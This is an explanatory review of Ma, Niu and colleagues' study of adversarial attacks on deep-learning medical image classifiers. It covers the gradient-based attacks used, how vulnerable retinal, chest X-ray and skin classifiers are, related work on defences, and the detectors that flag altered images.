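# Ma Xingjun's study of adversarial attacks on medical image analysis systems

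## What the study asked and how it was set up

A medical image classifier is a program, now usually a deep neural network, that sorts scans or photographs by diagnosis. Someone who knows how the network works can often make it give the wrong diagnosis by altering an image too slightly for a doctor to notice. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, studied how small these alterations can be and whether software can detect them. They reported that medical classifiers gave wrong answers after smaller changes than classifiers of everyday photographs usually require, and that a simple second program could tell altered images from untouched ones almost without error.

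Ma, Niu and colleagues posted the paper in July 2019 and published the final version in the journal *Pattern Recognition* in 2021 (volume 110, article 107332). Xingjun Ma and Yuhao Niu are equal first authors, and Feng Lu of Beihang University in China is the corresponding author. The other four authors are Lin Gu, Yisen Wang, Yitian Zhao and James Bailey. Ma worked at the University of Melbourne at the time and is now at Fudan University in Shanghai. Melbourne still lists Ma as an honorary fellow.

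### From pixels to a diagnosis

For a neural network, an image is a list of numbers. Every image in the study measures 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers. The network passes these through many layers of multiplication and addition, using weights that it acquired in training, and ends with one score per class, the logit. A formula known as softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For a classifier with two classes, healthy and diseased, it reads:

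p(diseased) = exp(z_diseased) / (exp(z_healthy) + exp(z_diseased))

Logits of 0 for healthy and 2 for diseased give a disease probability of 7.39/8.39, or 88%, and the network outputs the more probable class. The probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits, so an attacker can change the diagnosis by pushing that gap from 2 to just below 0.

Training adjusts a network's weights to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so it is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. During training, a computer calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. It can just as easily calculate the effect of a small change in each pixel. Most attacks need only this second calculation, which the attacker uses to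 adjust the image while leaving the weights unchanged.

### What counts as a small change

Christian Szegedy and six colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) for an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. They also found that an image altered to fool one network often fooled others, even networks trained on different images. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio reported in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) that networks misclassify adversarial examples far more often than images with much stronger random noise.

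Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simple explanation for this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a model only multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the products, moving every input by ε in whichever direction raises the sum will raise it by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights. With 150,528 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and a change of 1/255 per input, the sum rises by about 5.9, easily enough to overturn the gap of 2 in the example above. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a deep network behaves enough like a plain sum for the same arithmetic to apply.

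Ma and colleagues define "slightly" as changing no pixel value by more than ε, the perturbation size. In symbols, ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where x is the original image and x′ is the altered one. All 150,528 values can change at once, each by up to ε.

What a given ε amounts to depends on the pixel scale. Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and one step on that scale is one grey level. After division by 255 the scale runs from 0 to 1, and an ε of 1/255 is exactly one grey level. Ma and colleagues, however, normalise their images to a scale from −1 to 1. There one grey level is 2/255, and an ε of 1/255 is only half a level. They do not say on which of the two scales they measured ε, so the perturbation sizes in the paper are uncertain by a factor of two. (The smallest ε they tried, 0.2/255, is at most a fifth of a grey level. Saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file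 would round such a change away, so an attacker would have to alter the numbers after the file had been opened.)

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's structure and weights and can compute the gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights and often prepares the images on a substitute model, hoping they will also fool the real one. A targeted attack aims at a particular wrong answer, while an untargeted attack aims at any wrong answer. Ma and colleagues ran white-box, targeted attacks with the opposite diagnosis as the target. Their classifiers choose between only two diagnoses, so targeted and untargeted attacks are equivalent in this study.

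### The four attacks

The simplest of the attacks is the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues devised. In its targeted form it is a single line:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ℓ(x, target))

Here ℓ is the loss computed as if the target diagnosis were correct, and the gradient ∇ℓ measures how fast that loss rises as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient and discards its size.

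FGSM changes every pixel value at once, in a single step of size ε. For example, suppose ε is 1/255 and a pixel has a value of 120/255 on the 0 to 1 scale. If its gradient is +0.03, raising the pixel would make the target diagnosis less likely, so FGSM lowers it to 119/255. If the gradient is instead −0.0002, FGSM raises the pixel to 121/255, a full step even though the pixel has little effect on the diagnosis.

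The fast gradient sign method is limited because it uses only the gradient at the original image, and the gradient changes as the image does. The Basic Iterative Method (BIM), from Kurakin and colleagues, takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Ma and colleagues used 40 steps of ε/40, so no pixel could change by more than ε in total. If ε is one grey level, each step changes a pixel by a fortieth of a grey level, and the direction of change can reverse between steps if the pixel's gradient changes sign.

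Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) starts at a random point within the cap instead of at the original image, and its steps can add up to more than ε. If a step takes a pixel value past the cap, the method moves it back to the edge, which is the "projection" in the name. Ma and colleagues used 20 steps of ε/10, so a pixel can move 2ε in total, enough to cross its whole allowed range. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better, and PGD has since been regarded as the strongest "first-order" attack. Their evidence came from handwritten digits and the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset.

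The last attack, CW, takes its name from Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who presented it in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). It replaces the usual loss with one built on the logits. In the form that Ma and colleagues used, each step lowers

max(z_true − z_target, −κ)

which is the lead of the true class over the target class. The attack stops gaining once the target leads by κ, a margin that the attacker sets. According to *Feature Squeezing* (2017), working on logits is what makes the attack effective against defensive distillation, an early method of hardening networks. In Carlini and Wagner's own tests on CIFAR-10, averaged over target classes, their attack under a per-pixel cap always succeeded, with a mean change of 0.013. An iterative version of FGSM also always succeeded, at 0.014, while one-step FGSM reached its target only 51% of the time and needed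 0.029 when it did. So most of the gain comes from taking many steps, and rather little from the choice of loss.

| Attack | Steps | Step size | What each step lowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | ε | Loss for the target diagnosis |
| BIM | 40 | ε/40 | Loss for the target diagnosis |
| PGD | 20 | ε/10 | Loss for the target diagnosis, from a random start |
| CW | 20 | ε/10 | Lead of the true class's logit |

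Ma and colleagues ran CW inside the PGD procedure, so in their experiments the two attacks differ mainly in their loss function. All four attacks follow the sign of a gradient, with the same limit on how much each pixel can change, so they are closer to four settings of one method than to four independent attacks.

### Three diagnoses and one network

Ma and colleagues took their three tasks and their method of assembling the data from *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2019), which was first posted in 2018.

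One classifier detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. The images come from a public competition on the data science site Kaggle. Ma and colleagues merged the competition's five severity grades into two, separating moderate or worse cases from the rest. Another classifier detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in frontal chest X-rays. Its images are a random sample of the "normal" and "pneumothorax" classes in ChestX-ray8, a database of 108,948 X-rays. The third distinguishes melanoma, a skin cancer, from benign growths in close-up skin photographs from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration.

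| Task | Training images | Test images for building detectors | Test images for checking detectors | Accuracy before attack | AUC before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 75,397 | 8,515 | 2,129 | 91.03% | 81.91% |
| Chest X-ray | 53,219 | 6,706 | 1,677 | 94.89% | 73.87% |
| Skin | 18,438 | 426 | 107 | 87.62% | 78.74% |

The skin test set is very small. The final check of the detectors uses only 107 images, so each image counts for nearly a percentage point.

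AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher probability of disease than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect ranking gives 100%. A successful attack can push AUC towards 0% by making the classifier rank diseased images below healthy ones. AUC is a useful check on accuracy, which can be high merely because most of the images are healthy and the classifier usually answers "healthy".

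Ma and colleagues' baseline accuracies match those of Finlayson and colleagues on the same three tasks to the first decimal, but their baseline AUCs are 7 to 20 points lower than the 91.0%, 93.7% and 85.8% that Finlayson and colleagues report. Ma and colleagues do not explain the gap. Calculating AUC from the classifiers' yes-or-no answers instead of their probabilities could produce a gap like this.

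All three classifiers start from ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Ma and colleagues replaced its top layer with a layer of 128 units followed by a layer of two, one for each diagnosis. They trained each network for 200 passes through the medical images, which they randomly rotated, shifted and flipped. They then froze the weights so that every attack on a given task targeted the same model.

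### What earlier studies had left open

Two groups had already attacked medical networks. Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, used adversarial examples as a stress test for choosing between models. They trained three networks to sort skin lesions into ten classes and three others to outline brain structures in MRI scans. They attacked each network with images prepared on independently trained models. The skin classifiers' accuracy fell by about 7 to 25 percentage points, averaged over the attacks. The brain networks lost about 20 to 41 points of Dice score, which measures how much the predicted outline overlaps the true one.

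Paschali and colleagues were interested in how much the loss of accuracy under attack varied between models. An ordinary test set would not have revealed the difference between two of the skin classifiers, InceptionV4 and the much smaller MobileNet. They were almost equally accurate on clean images, at 81% and 80%, but under attack InceptionV4 lost 18 points and MobileNet lost 25.

Finlayson and colleagues got far more dramatic results on the three tasks that Ma and colleagues later adopted, also with ResNet-50. Their white-box PGD attack ran for 20 steps and cut accuracy to 0% on every task. For a black-box attack they prepared the images on a separately trained copy of the same architecture. Accuracy then fell to 0.01% on retinal photographs, 15.1% on X-rays and 37.9% on skin photographs. They also tried a visible patch that an attacker could paste onto any image. The white-box patches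 left accuracy below 1%, and the black-box patches below 10%. Ordinary patches, cut from the images that the model had classified most confidently, left it between 67.5% and 92.1%, so the damage was not just a matter of covering part of the picture. (The introduction to Ma and colleagues' paper credits Paschali and colleagues with a fall in accuracy from above 87% to almost 0%. Those figures match the results of Finlayson and colleagues.)

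Finlayson and colleagues ran PGD at a single perturbation size, 0.02, which is about five grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, or half that if they run from −1 to 1. Testing one size could not show how much weaker the attack could be and still work, or whether a classifier of everyday photographs would have withstood a stronger one. Ma and colleagues asked whether medical images are as easy to attack as natural ones, and why they might differ. They varied the perturbation size, ε, from 0.2/255 to 5/255 to find the point at which the classifiers failed. They also asked how well software can detect the attacks, which to their knowledge nobody had yet tried with medical images. They trained detectors on part of each test set and checked them on the rest.

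## Why small changes fooled the medical classifiers

Ma and colleagues revised their study before the journal published it. In the final version, they trained the networks for 300 passes instead of 200 and described the attacks as untargeted, which makes no difference when a classifier has only two answers. They also reported a weaker chest X-ray classifier, with an accuracy of 93.99% and an AUC of 61.25% before any attack, compared with 94.89% and 73.87% in the earlier version.

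At a perturbation size of 1/255, three of the four attacks left every classifier with an accuracy below 0.5%.

| Accuracy (%) at ε = 1/255 | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.03 | 93.99 | 87.62 |
| FGSM | 1.15 | 1.90 | 29.98 |
| BIM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| PGD | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| CW | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

The one-step FGSM did almost as well on retinal photographs and X-rays but failed on nearly a third of the skin images. The skin percentages fit a base of 467 images, the number the classifier got right before the attack. On that base, 0.21% is one image and 0.43% is two, so the BIM and PGD results differ by one image.

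The chest X-ray classifier had an AUC of 61.25% before the attack, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. If Ma and colleagues calculated AUC from yes-or-no answers, that figure is the average of the share of collapsed lungs the classifier caught and the share of healthy lungs it cleared. A classifier that cleared 98% of healthy lungs would then have caught only about a quarter of the collapsed ones. Its failure under attack is therefore weak evidence of how a good X-ray classifier would fare. But the retinal and skin classifiers, which had AUCs of around 80%, also failed at the same perturbation size.

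Ma and colleagues also trained X-ray classifiers with three classes (adding "mass") and four (adding "nodule"), and attacked them at an even smaller ε of 0.3/255. FGSM reduced accuracy to 16.26% with two classes, 10.07% with three and 3.01% with four. BIM reduced it to 1.60%, 0.72% and 0.19%, and PGD to 0.56%, 0.30% and 0.08%. Under CW, accuracy was higher with three classes (1.84%) than with two (0.49%), but lowest with four (0.17%). Ma and colleagues concluded that classifiers with more classes are even more vulnerable. That is plausible, because an untargeted attack only has to move an image into the nearest wrong class. But the classifiers with more classes were also less accurate before the attack (90.01% and 84.26%), so more of their images may already have been close to a wrong class.

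An ε of 0.3/255 is less than a third of a grey level on either of the possible pixel scales, so saving the image as an 8-bit file would round the changes away. The comparison between two, three and four classes therefore measures how sensitive the networks are, but an attacker could not deliver those images as ordinary files. At 1/255 the change is either a full grey level, which survives rounding, or exactly half a level, which might not.

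### Were everyday photographs really harder to attack?

Ma and colleagues write that targeted attacks on classifiers of everyday photographs often need a perturbation larger than 8/255. They took this benchmark from a graph by Kurakin and colleagues rather than measuring it themselves, and Kurakin's experiment differed from theirs in several ways.

Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a different network, and aimed for the class that it considered least likely out of 1,000. Turning a dog into an aeroplane is a harder task than turning "diseased" into "healthy" when those are the only two options. Their attack also moved in steps of a whole grey level, with about ten steps at ε = 8 and only two or three at ε = 2, where Ma and colleagues took 20 or 40 much finer ones. And they tried nothing smaller than two grey levels. At that size, a one-step untargeted attack had already halved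 the network's accuracy. (One difference works in the other direction. Kurakin and colleagues measured ε in grey levels, so if Ma and colleagues measured theirs on the scale from −1 to 1, the medical perturbations were only half as large as they look beside the benchmark.)

Later attacks on photographs need much less than 8/255. *PGD-Imp* (2024) reports a targeted attack that fooled an ImageNet ResNet-50 every time while changing no pixel by more than 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Ma and colleagues used the same architecture, and an untargeted attack would presumably need even smaller changes. The medical classifiers still look easier to fool, but by a factor much smaller than eight.

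A fair test would use the same network, image size, number of classes and attack for medical images and ordinary photographs. Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021), in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, came closer to this than Ma and colleagues did. They trained one architecture, VGG16, to recognise cancer in CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI, and to classify the small photographs of CIFAR-10. A PGD attack with ε = 0.002 cut accuracy from 75.41% to 26.92% on CT, from 76.43% to 27.68% on mammograms and from 93.64% to 24.32% on MRI. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 86.13% to 81.93%.

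At ε = 0.006, accuracy was 23.57% on mammograms and 6.36% on MRI, exactly the shares of images the two classifiers had got wrong before the attack. The attack probably reversed every answer, including the wrong ones. If so, the remaining accuracy is not evidence of robustness.

However, the CT and MRI images measured 224 by 224 pixels and the mammograms 116 by 116, while the CIFAR-10 photographs measured only 32 by 32. The CT and MRI images therefore gave the attacker 49 times as many numbers to adjust as the photographs did. If a network were a plain weighted sum, with the same average weight at both image sizes, Goodfellow and colleagues' arithmetic implies that an attack on the larger images would need an ε only one forty-ninth as large. Real networks are not plain sums, and their weights may change in size as the image grows. But image size alone could account for the gap that Joel and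 colleagues found, which was only about tenfold. Half of the medical images failed once ε reached roughly 0.001 to 0.002, while ε had to exceed 0.01 before half of the CIFAR-10 images failed.

Medical tasks also differ greatly from one another. In *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wasserman (2022) attacked ResNet-50 classifiers for tasks closely matching Ma and colleagues' three. The skin classifier's accuracy fell to 0% by ε = 0.01, while the retinal classifier had lost only about 3% at that point. The chest X-ray classifier was still 80.5% accurate at ε = 0.32. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, that ε would allow changes of up to 82 grey levels, which should ruin an X-ray. The X-ray result is therefore more likely to reflect a failed attack, or a classifier that labels nearly every image "healthy", than real robustness. Even so, the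 results make it hard to assume that all medical images are equally vulnerable.

### Texture and surplus weights

Ma and colleagues suggested two explanations for the vulnerability they found. One is that the rich biological textures in medical images may draw the network's attention to areas with no bearing on the diagnosis. For several medical and natural images, they drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels where a small change would alter the loss most. The high-attention areas were much larger in some medical images than in the natural ones.

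Wide areas of this kind would help an attacker. For a very small ε, an attack like FGSM raises the loss by roughly

ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

where gᵢ is the gradient at pixel value i. If the area with large gradients doubles, the total roughly doubles too, and half the ε has the same effect. But a saliency map is a picture of these gradients, so a large bright area is close to being another description of the vulnerability. It leaves open whether texture is the cause. Ma and colleagues did not test this by, say, smoothing the textures away and attacking again. They also called the explanation partial, since some natural images have complex textures as well.

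A network can be vulnerable even when its images contain no biological texture. Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, attacked a network for detecting faint inserts in CT scans of a plastic test object. Their one-step attack produced wrong confidence scores for up to 75% of images, with changes too small to see. In the successful attacks, some measures of fine local texture shifted consistently, while most statistics of the whole image stayed stable. Texture may therefore still play some part, in a broader sense that includes scanner noise.

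Ma and colleagues gave more emphasis to their other explanation, that ResNet-50 is overparameterized for these tasks. They averaged the output of one of its intermediate layers over all channels and found simple patterns for medical images but complex shapes for natural ones. They argued that a network with far more weights than it needs for simple patterns ends up with a sharp loss landscape, in which even small changes to the image raise the loss steeply.

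To plot this landscape they took an image x and two directions in which to change it. The first, g, was the sign of the gradient in the classifier itself. The second, g⊥, came from the gradients of separately trained substitute models. They then calculated the loss at

x + ε₁g + ε₂g⊥

while raising ε₁ and ε₂ from 0 to 8/255, and drew it as the height of a surface above a grid. The surfaces around the medical images rose very steeply, while those around the natural images were nearly flat.

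The plots show that these classifiers were sensitive around these images, in two directions out of 150,528, but not why. A white-box attack exploits a steep rise in loss along g, so the plots mostly restate the attack results. Steepness also depends on how confident a network is. Multiplying its logits by ten would make the loss climb about ten times as fast once the answer was wrong, without changing any diagnosis. Ma and colleagues also plotted no smaller network for comparison, which a claim about surplus weights would require.

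### Testing the role of network size

Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022) varied the network in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*. They trained ResNets with 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers, and a plain five-layer network called CBR-LargeT, to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, melanoma in skin photographs and several diseases in cross-sectional scans of the retina. They trained each network ten times from random weights. Average accuracy before attack was between 95% and 97.5% for every network, so differences under attack could not come from some networks being better at the task.

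| Accuracy (%) under PGD | Chest X-ray, ε = 1 | Skin, ε = 0.1 | Retinal scan, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network | 88.37 | 92.63 | 78.35 |
| ResNet-8 | 15.07 | 53.30 | 55.85 |
| ResNet-20 | 7.10 | 38.17 | 35.23 |
| ResNet-32 | 0.43 | 41.83 | 37.98 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.83 | 43.63 | 36.13 |

Their ε appears to be in grey levels, because an ε of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1 would allow any image to become any other. For each task, they chose the ε that gave the widest gap between the most and least robust networks, so the table shows the largest contrast.

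Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that simpler networks are more robust, and advised medical practitioners who lack the means to defend a model to choose the smallest one that performs adequately. But their five-layer network is simple only in having few layers. Each layer uses large 7-by-7 filters, and the number of filters doubles with each layer, from 32 to 512, for a total of about 8.5 million weights. They do not give the counts for their ResNets. A standard ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, but the depths they used (8, 20, 32 and 50) also fit the 6n + 2 pattern of a much slimmer ResNet family for CIFAR-10, whose 20-layer and 32-layer members have only 0.27 and 0.46 million. If they used that family, their "least complex" network had by far the most weights. Even in the wider design, an eight-layer ResNet would probably have fewer than 8.5 million, and ResNet-8 kept only 15.07%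 on X-rays.

So the number of weights poorly explains the largest gap in the table. The five-layer network also differs from the ResNets in its filters and pooling, and it lacks skip connections, which carry a signal past some of a ResNet's layers. Among the ResNets, which share a design, the evidence that size affects robustness is modest. Robustness falls with depth on X-rays, but on the other two tasks only ResNet-8 differs noticeably from the three deeper networks, which are about equally robust.

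Rodriguez and colleagues also discuss a different explanation, which earlier researchers developed using natural images. Some patterns in an image do predict the right answer, but only weakly, and a tiny change can reverse them. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that improves its accuracy, including these "nonrobust features". *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the idea to biomedical images. If this explanation is right, the vulnerability comes from the training images and what training rewards, so even a network with no surplus weights could have it.

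### Training on altered images

If ordinary training is the problem, changing the training might help. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network while it is learning and trains it on the altered images. Formally, training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average of

max ℓ(θ, x + δ, y), with no entry of δ larger than ε

where y is the correct diagnosis. The inner maximum is the attacker's best move, which a developer usually approximates with a few steps of PGD.

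Rodriguez and colleagues used adversarial training on their four ResNets but not on the five-layer network. On X-rays at ε = 10, accuracy under attack was 82.14% for ResNet-8 and 61.11% for ResNet-50. ResNet-8 also did best on skin photographs at ε = 1, with 82.37%, but ResNet-32 was close behind at 80.01%. On retinal scans at ε = 4, ResNet-50 did better than ResNet-8, with 67.95% against 47.28%. ResNet-50 also had the best accuracy on unaltered retinal scans, at 88.67%. Rodriguez and colleagues inferred that the network with the highest ordinary accuracy after adversarial training will probably be the most robust, and that size matters mainly when ordinary accuracies are similar. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that medical classifiers are fragile because they have surplus weights.

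The X-ray result also gives no evidence that X-rays are inherently easy to attack. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports attacks on a hardened classifier for a reduced version of ImageNet. That classifier kept about 75% accuracy at a perturbation size of 2/255, but only 0.8% to 12.8% at 10/255, depending on the attack. The hardened X-ray classifier did far better at what seems to be the same size. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the X-ray classifier had only two classes to separate and was tested with a 20-step attack that may have been weaker.

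Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images, from 96.90% to 89.90% for ResNet-50 on X-rays and from 95.07% to 62.77% for ResNet-32 on retinal scans. Joel and colleagues found that it greatly improved accuracy on attacked cancer images but did not fully restore it. Under PGD with ε = 0.002, accuracy rose from about 25% on each task to 67.72% on CT, 63.39% on mammograms and 87.20% on MRI. The benefit shrank as the attacks grew larger.

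More recent studies report defenses that reduce performance less. Balli and colleagues cut the success rate of a Carlini–Wagner attack on their network's confidence scores from about 50% to 7% without harming its task performance. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, combined adversarial training with data augmentation, which means training on varied copies of each image. On mammograms, X-rays and ultrasound, the combination withstood attacks better than six other training methods and kept high accuracy on unaltered images.

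### Attackers who cannot see the weights

All of Ma and colleagues' attacks assume full access to the network. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) considered black-box attacks more realistic and studied how much these attacks depend on the attacker's substitute model. They used Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes. The perturbation size was 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 2.5 grey levels. The table gives the target network's average AUC under FGSM and PGD when all the networks started from random weights.

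| Attacker's substitute model | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, same data | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same architecture, other data | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Other architecture, same data | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Other architecture, other data | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Other architecture, half as much other data | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

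An attacker who matched both the target's architecture and its training data pushed the retinal classifier's AUC below chance. When neither matched, the AUC stayed at 0.66, and it reached 0.80 only when the attacker also had half as many training images. The unmatched training data came from the same public collection as the target's, so an attacker with images from a different hospital might do worse.

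Bortsova and colleagues used these experiments to dispute the claim that medical systems are easy to attack. They observed that in the black-box setting, the changes became visible before the attacks became strong. They also objected to comparing applications by ε alone, because the same ε can produce more visible changes in one kind of image than in another. At ε = 0.02, the changes were already faintly visible in X-rays but almost imperceptible in retinal and lymph node images. The lead authors judged visibility by comparing images side by side, and a computed measure of similarity supported their judgement. They acknowledged that a blinded study with medical experts would be better.

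Bortsova and colleagues' own results with pre-trained networks weaken their objection. When the target and substitute both started from ImageNet weights and shared an architecture and training data, the same barely visible perturbation (ε = 0.02) cut the retinal classifier's AUC from 0.94 to 0.00. The AUC still fell to 0.24 when the architectures differed. Pre-training also made the X-ray classifiers easier to attack, but it made the lymph node classifiers harder to attack. Bortsova and colleagues think pre-trained networks make similar mistakes because they keep some of what they learned from ImageNet. Ma and colleagues' classifiers all started from ImageNet weights, so the pre-trained results are more relevant to their retinal classifier.

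## Why the altered images were easy to detect

The tiny changes that fooled the medical classifiers left large traces inside the networks. Ma and colleagues looked for these traces with four detectors, which are separate classifiers that judge whether an image is adversarially altered. They scored each detector by AUC, which measures how reliably it ranks altered images above untouched ones.

### Four ways to spot an altered image

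Ma and colleagues first discarded the images that the medical classifier misclassified. They attacked the rest with FGSM, BIM, PGD and CW, ran the original and altered versions through the classifier, and recorded numbers from its layers. They then trained the detectors on about four-fifths of the images and tested them on the remainder.

The second part had only 107 skin photographs. At the classifier's accuracy of 87.62%, about 94 of them would have remained after the misclassified images were discarded. A detector that misses 3% of attacks would still catch all 94 about 6% of the time, so even a perfect score on the skin images doesn't rule out a miss rate of a few percent.

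The kernel density detector comes from Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. It treats each image as a point whose coordinates are its deep features, the numbers that the network computes just before its answer. Ma and colleagues' networks have 128 of them. The detector then measures how closely the training images of the predicted class crowd around that point:

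KD(x) = average over x′ of exp(−‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² / σ²)

Here f(x) is the list of deep features, x′ runs over the training images of that class, and σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution falls with distance. A training image at the same point contributes 1, one at a distance of σ contributes 0.37, and one at 2σ contributes 0.018. A genuine photograph of a diseased retina should lie close to other diseased retinas and score high, while an image altered to be classified as diseased should lie farther from them and score low.

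Ma and colleagues print this formula without the minus sign. As printed, a training image at a distance of 2σ would contribute 54.6, and the density estimate would grow as the neighbours moved away. Feinman and colleagues include the minus sign, so its absence is almost certainly a misprint.

Xingjun Ma had proposed the second measure, local intrinsic dimensionality or LID, in an earlier paper: Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*. It estimates how many dimensions the points around an image fill. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples its area, while in solid space doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight. The speed at which neighbours accumulate with distance therefore reveals the dimension. If r₁ to rₙ are the distances to the n nearest neighbours, from closest to farthest, the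 estimate is

LID(x) = −1 / [average of log(rᵢ / rₙ)]

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates the number of dimensions in the data around an image from the distances to its nearest neighbours. Three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give an LID of 1.4. Three at 3, 3.5 and 4 give 7.1, because nearly all of them lie at the outer edge, as neighbours do in a space of many dimensions. Ma, Li and colleagues argued that normal images lie on surfaces with few dimensions, while an attack can move an image off its surface in any direction. The altered image then has neighbours from several surfaces, which raises its LID. The detector calculates an LID score for each layer of the network and combines the scores using logistic regression, which turns their weighted sum into a probability.

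The other two detectors use the deep features more directly. One passes all 128 to a random forest, which classifies by majority vote among many decision trees. The other quantizes them, replacing each exact value with a coarse code such as 0 or 1, then passes the codes to a support vector machine, which compares them with codes from known examples. This method comes from *SafetyNet* (2017), which used coarse codes to try to make the detector itself harder to attack.

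### What the detectors scored

The detectors that used kernel density and unquantized deep features did best. The table gives each detector's AUC under the one-step FGSM, and then its lowest AUC under the three multi-step attacks.

| AUC (%), FGSM / lowest of BIM, PGD and CW | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 100.00 / 100.00 | 99.29 / 100.00 | 100.00 / 100.00 |
| LID | 94.20 / 99.20 | 78.40 / 95.20 | 64.83 / 92.72 |
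| Deep features | 99.97 / 99.99 | 99.97 / 100.00 | 98.65 / 99.48 |
| Quantized deep features | 98.87 / 99.82 | 87.63 / 92.07 | 86.53 / 89.27 |

The perfect score for kernel density on skin images is odd. FGSM left nearly a third of the skin diagnoses unchanged at a perturbation size of 1/255, yet a single density score per image separated every altered photograph from every untouched one. Ma and colleagues do not say which perturbation size they used in the detection tests. A larger one would make the result easier to understand.

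Ma and colleagues concluded that attacks on medical images are much easier to detect than attacks on natural images. They say the same detectors often score below 80% on natural images against attacks such as FGSM and BIM. Their main evidence is the 2018 LID paper, which used handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and photographs of house numbers (SVHN). That paper tested two versions of BIM. One stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image. The other always takes a fixed number of steps and is the fairer comparison, because BIM also did so in the medical study.

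| AUC (%) | Kernel density, FGSM | LID, FGSM | Kernel density, BIM | LID, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 100.00 | 94.20 | 100.00 | 99.63 |
| Chest X-ray | 99.29 | 78.40 | 100.00 | 96.92 |
| Skin | 100.00 | 64.83 | 100.00 | 95.37 |
| MNIST | 78.12 | 96.89 | 98.61 | 99.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.92 | 82.38 | 98.70 | 99.78 |
| SVHN | 70.39 | 97.61 | 99.57 | 99.72 |

Under fixed-step BIM, both detectors did about as well on natural images as on medical ones. The large advantage for medical images appears only for kernel density under FGSM, and LID did worse on X-rays and skin photographs than on any of the three natural datasets. The natural-image detectors' task was also harder, because Ma, Li and colleagues required them to accept images with random noise as well as untouched images, whereas the medical paper describes only untouched images as the negative class.

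The more basic finding, that ordinary attacks on medical images are easy to detect, has held up better. In *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, Yao, He and colleagues (2020) used much stronger classifiers, with AUCs of 99.5% on retinal photographs and 97.0% on chest X-rays before any attack. The kernel density and LID detectors still scored between 98.8% and 100% against BIM, PGD and CW. But a detector based on the network's uncertainty scored only 61.9% on retinal photographs and 49.2% on X-rays under PGD.

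### Did the detectors recognise unfamiliar attacks?

A hospital cannot know which attack it will face, so a useful detector has to recognise attacks it was not trained on. Ma and colleagues trained detectors on FGSM alone or PGD alone and tested them on the other three attacks, and the AUC was 100% in every test.

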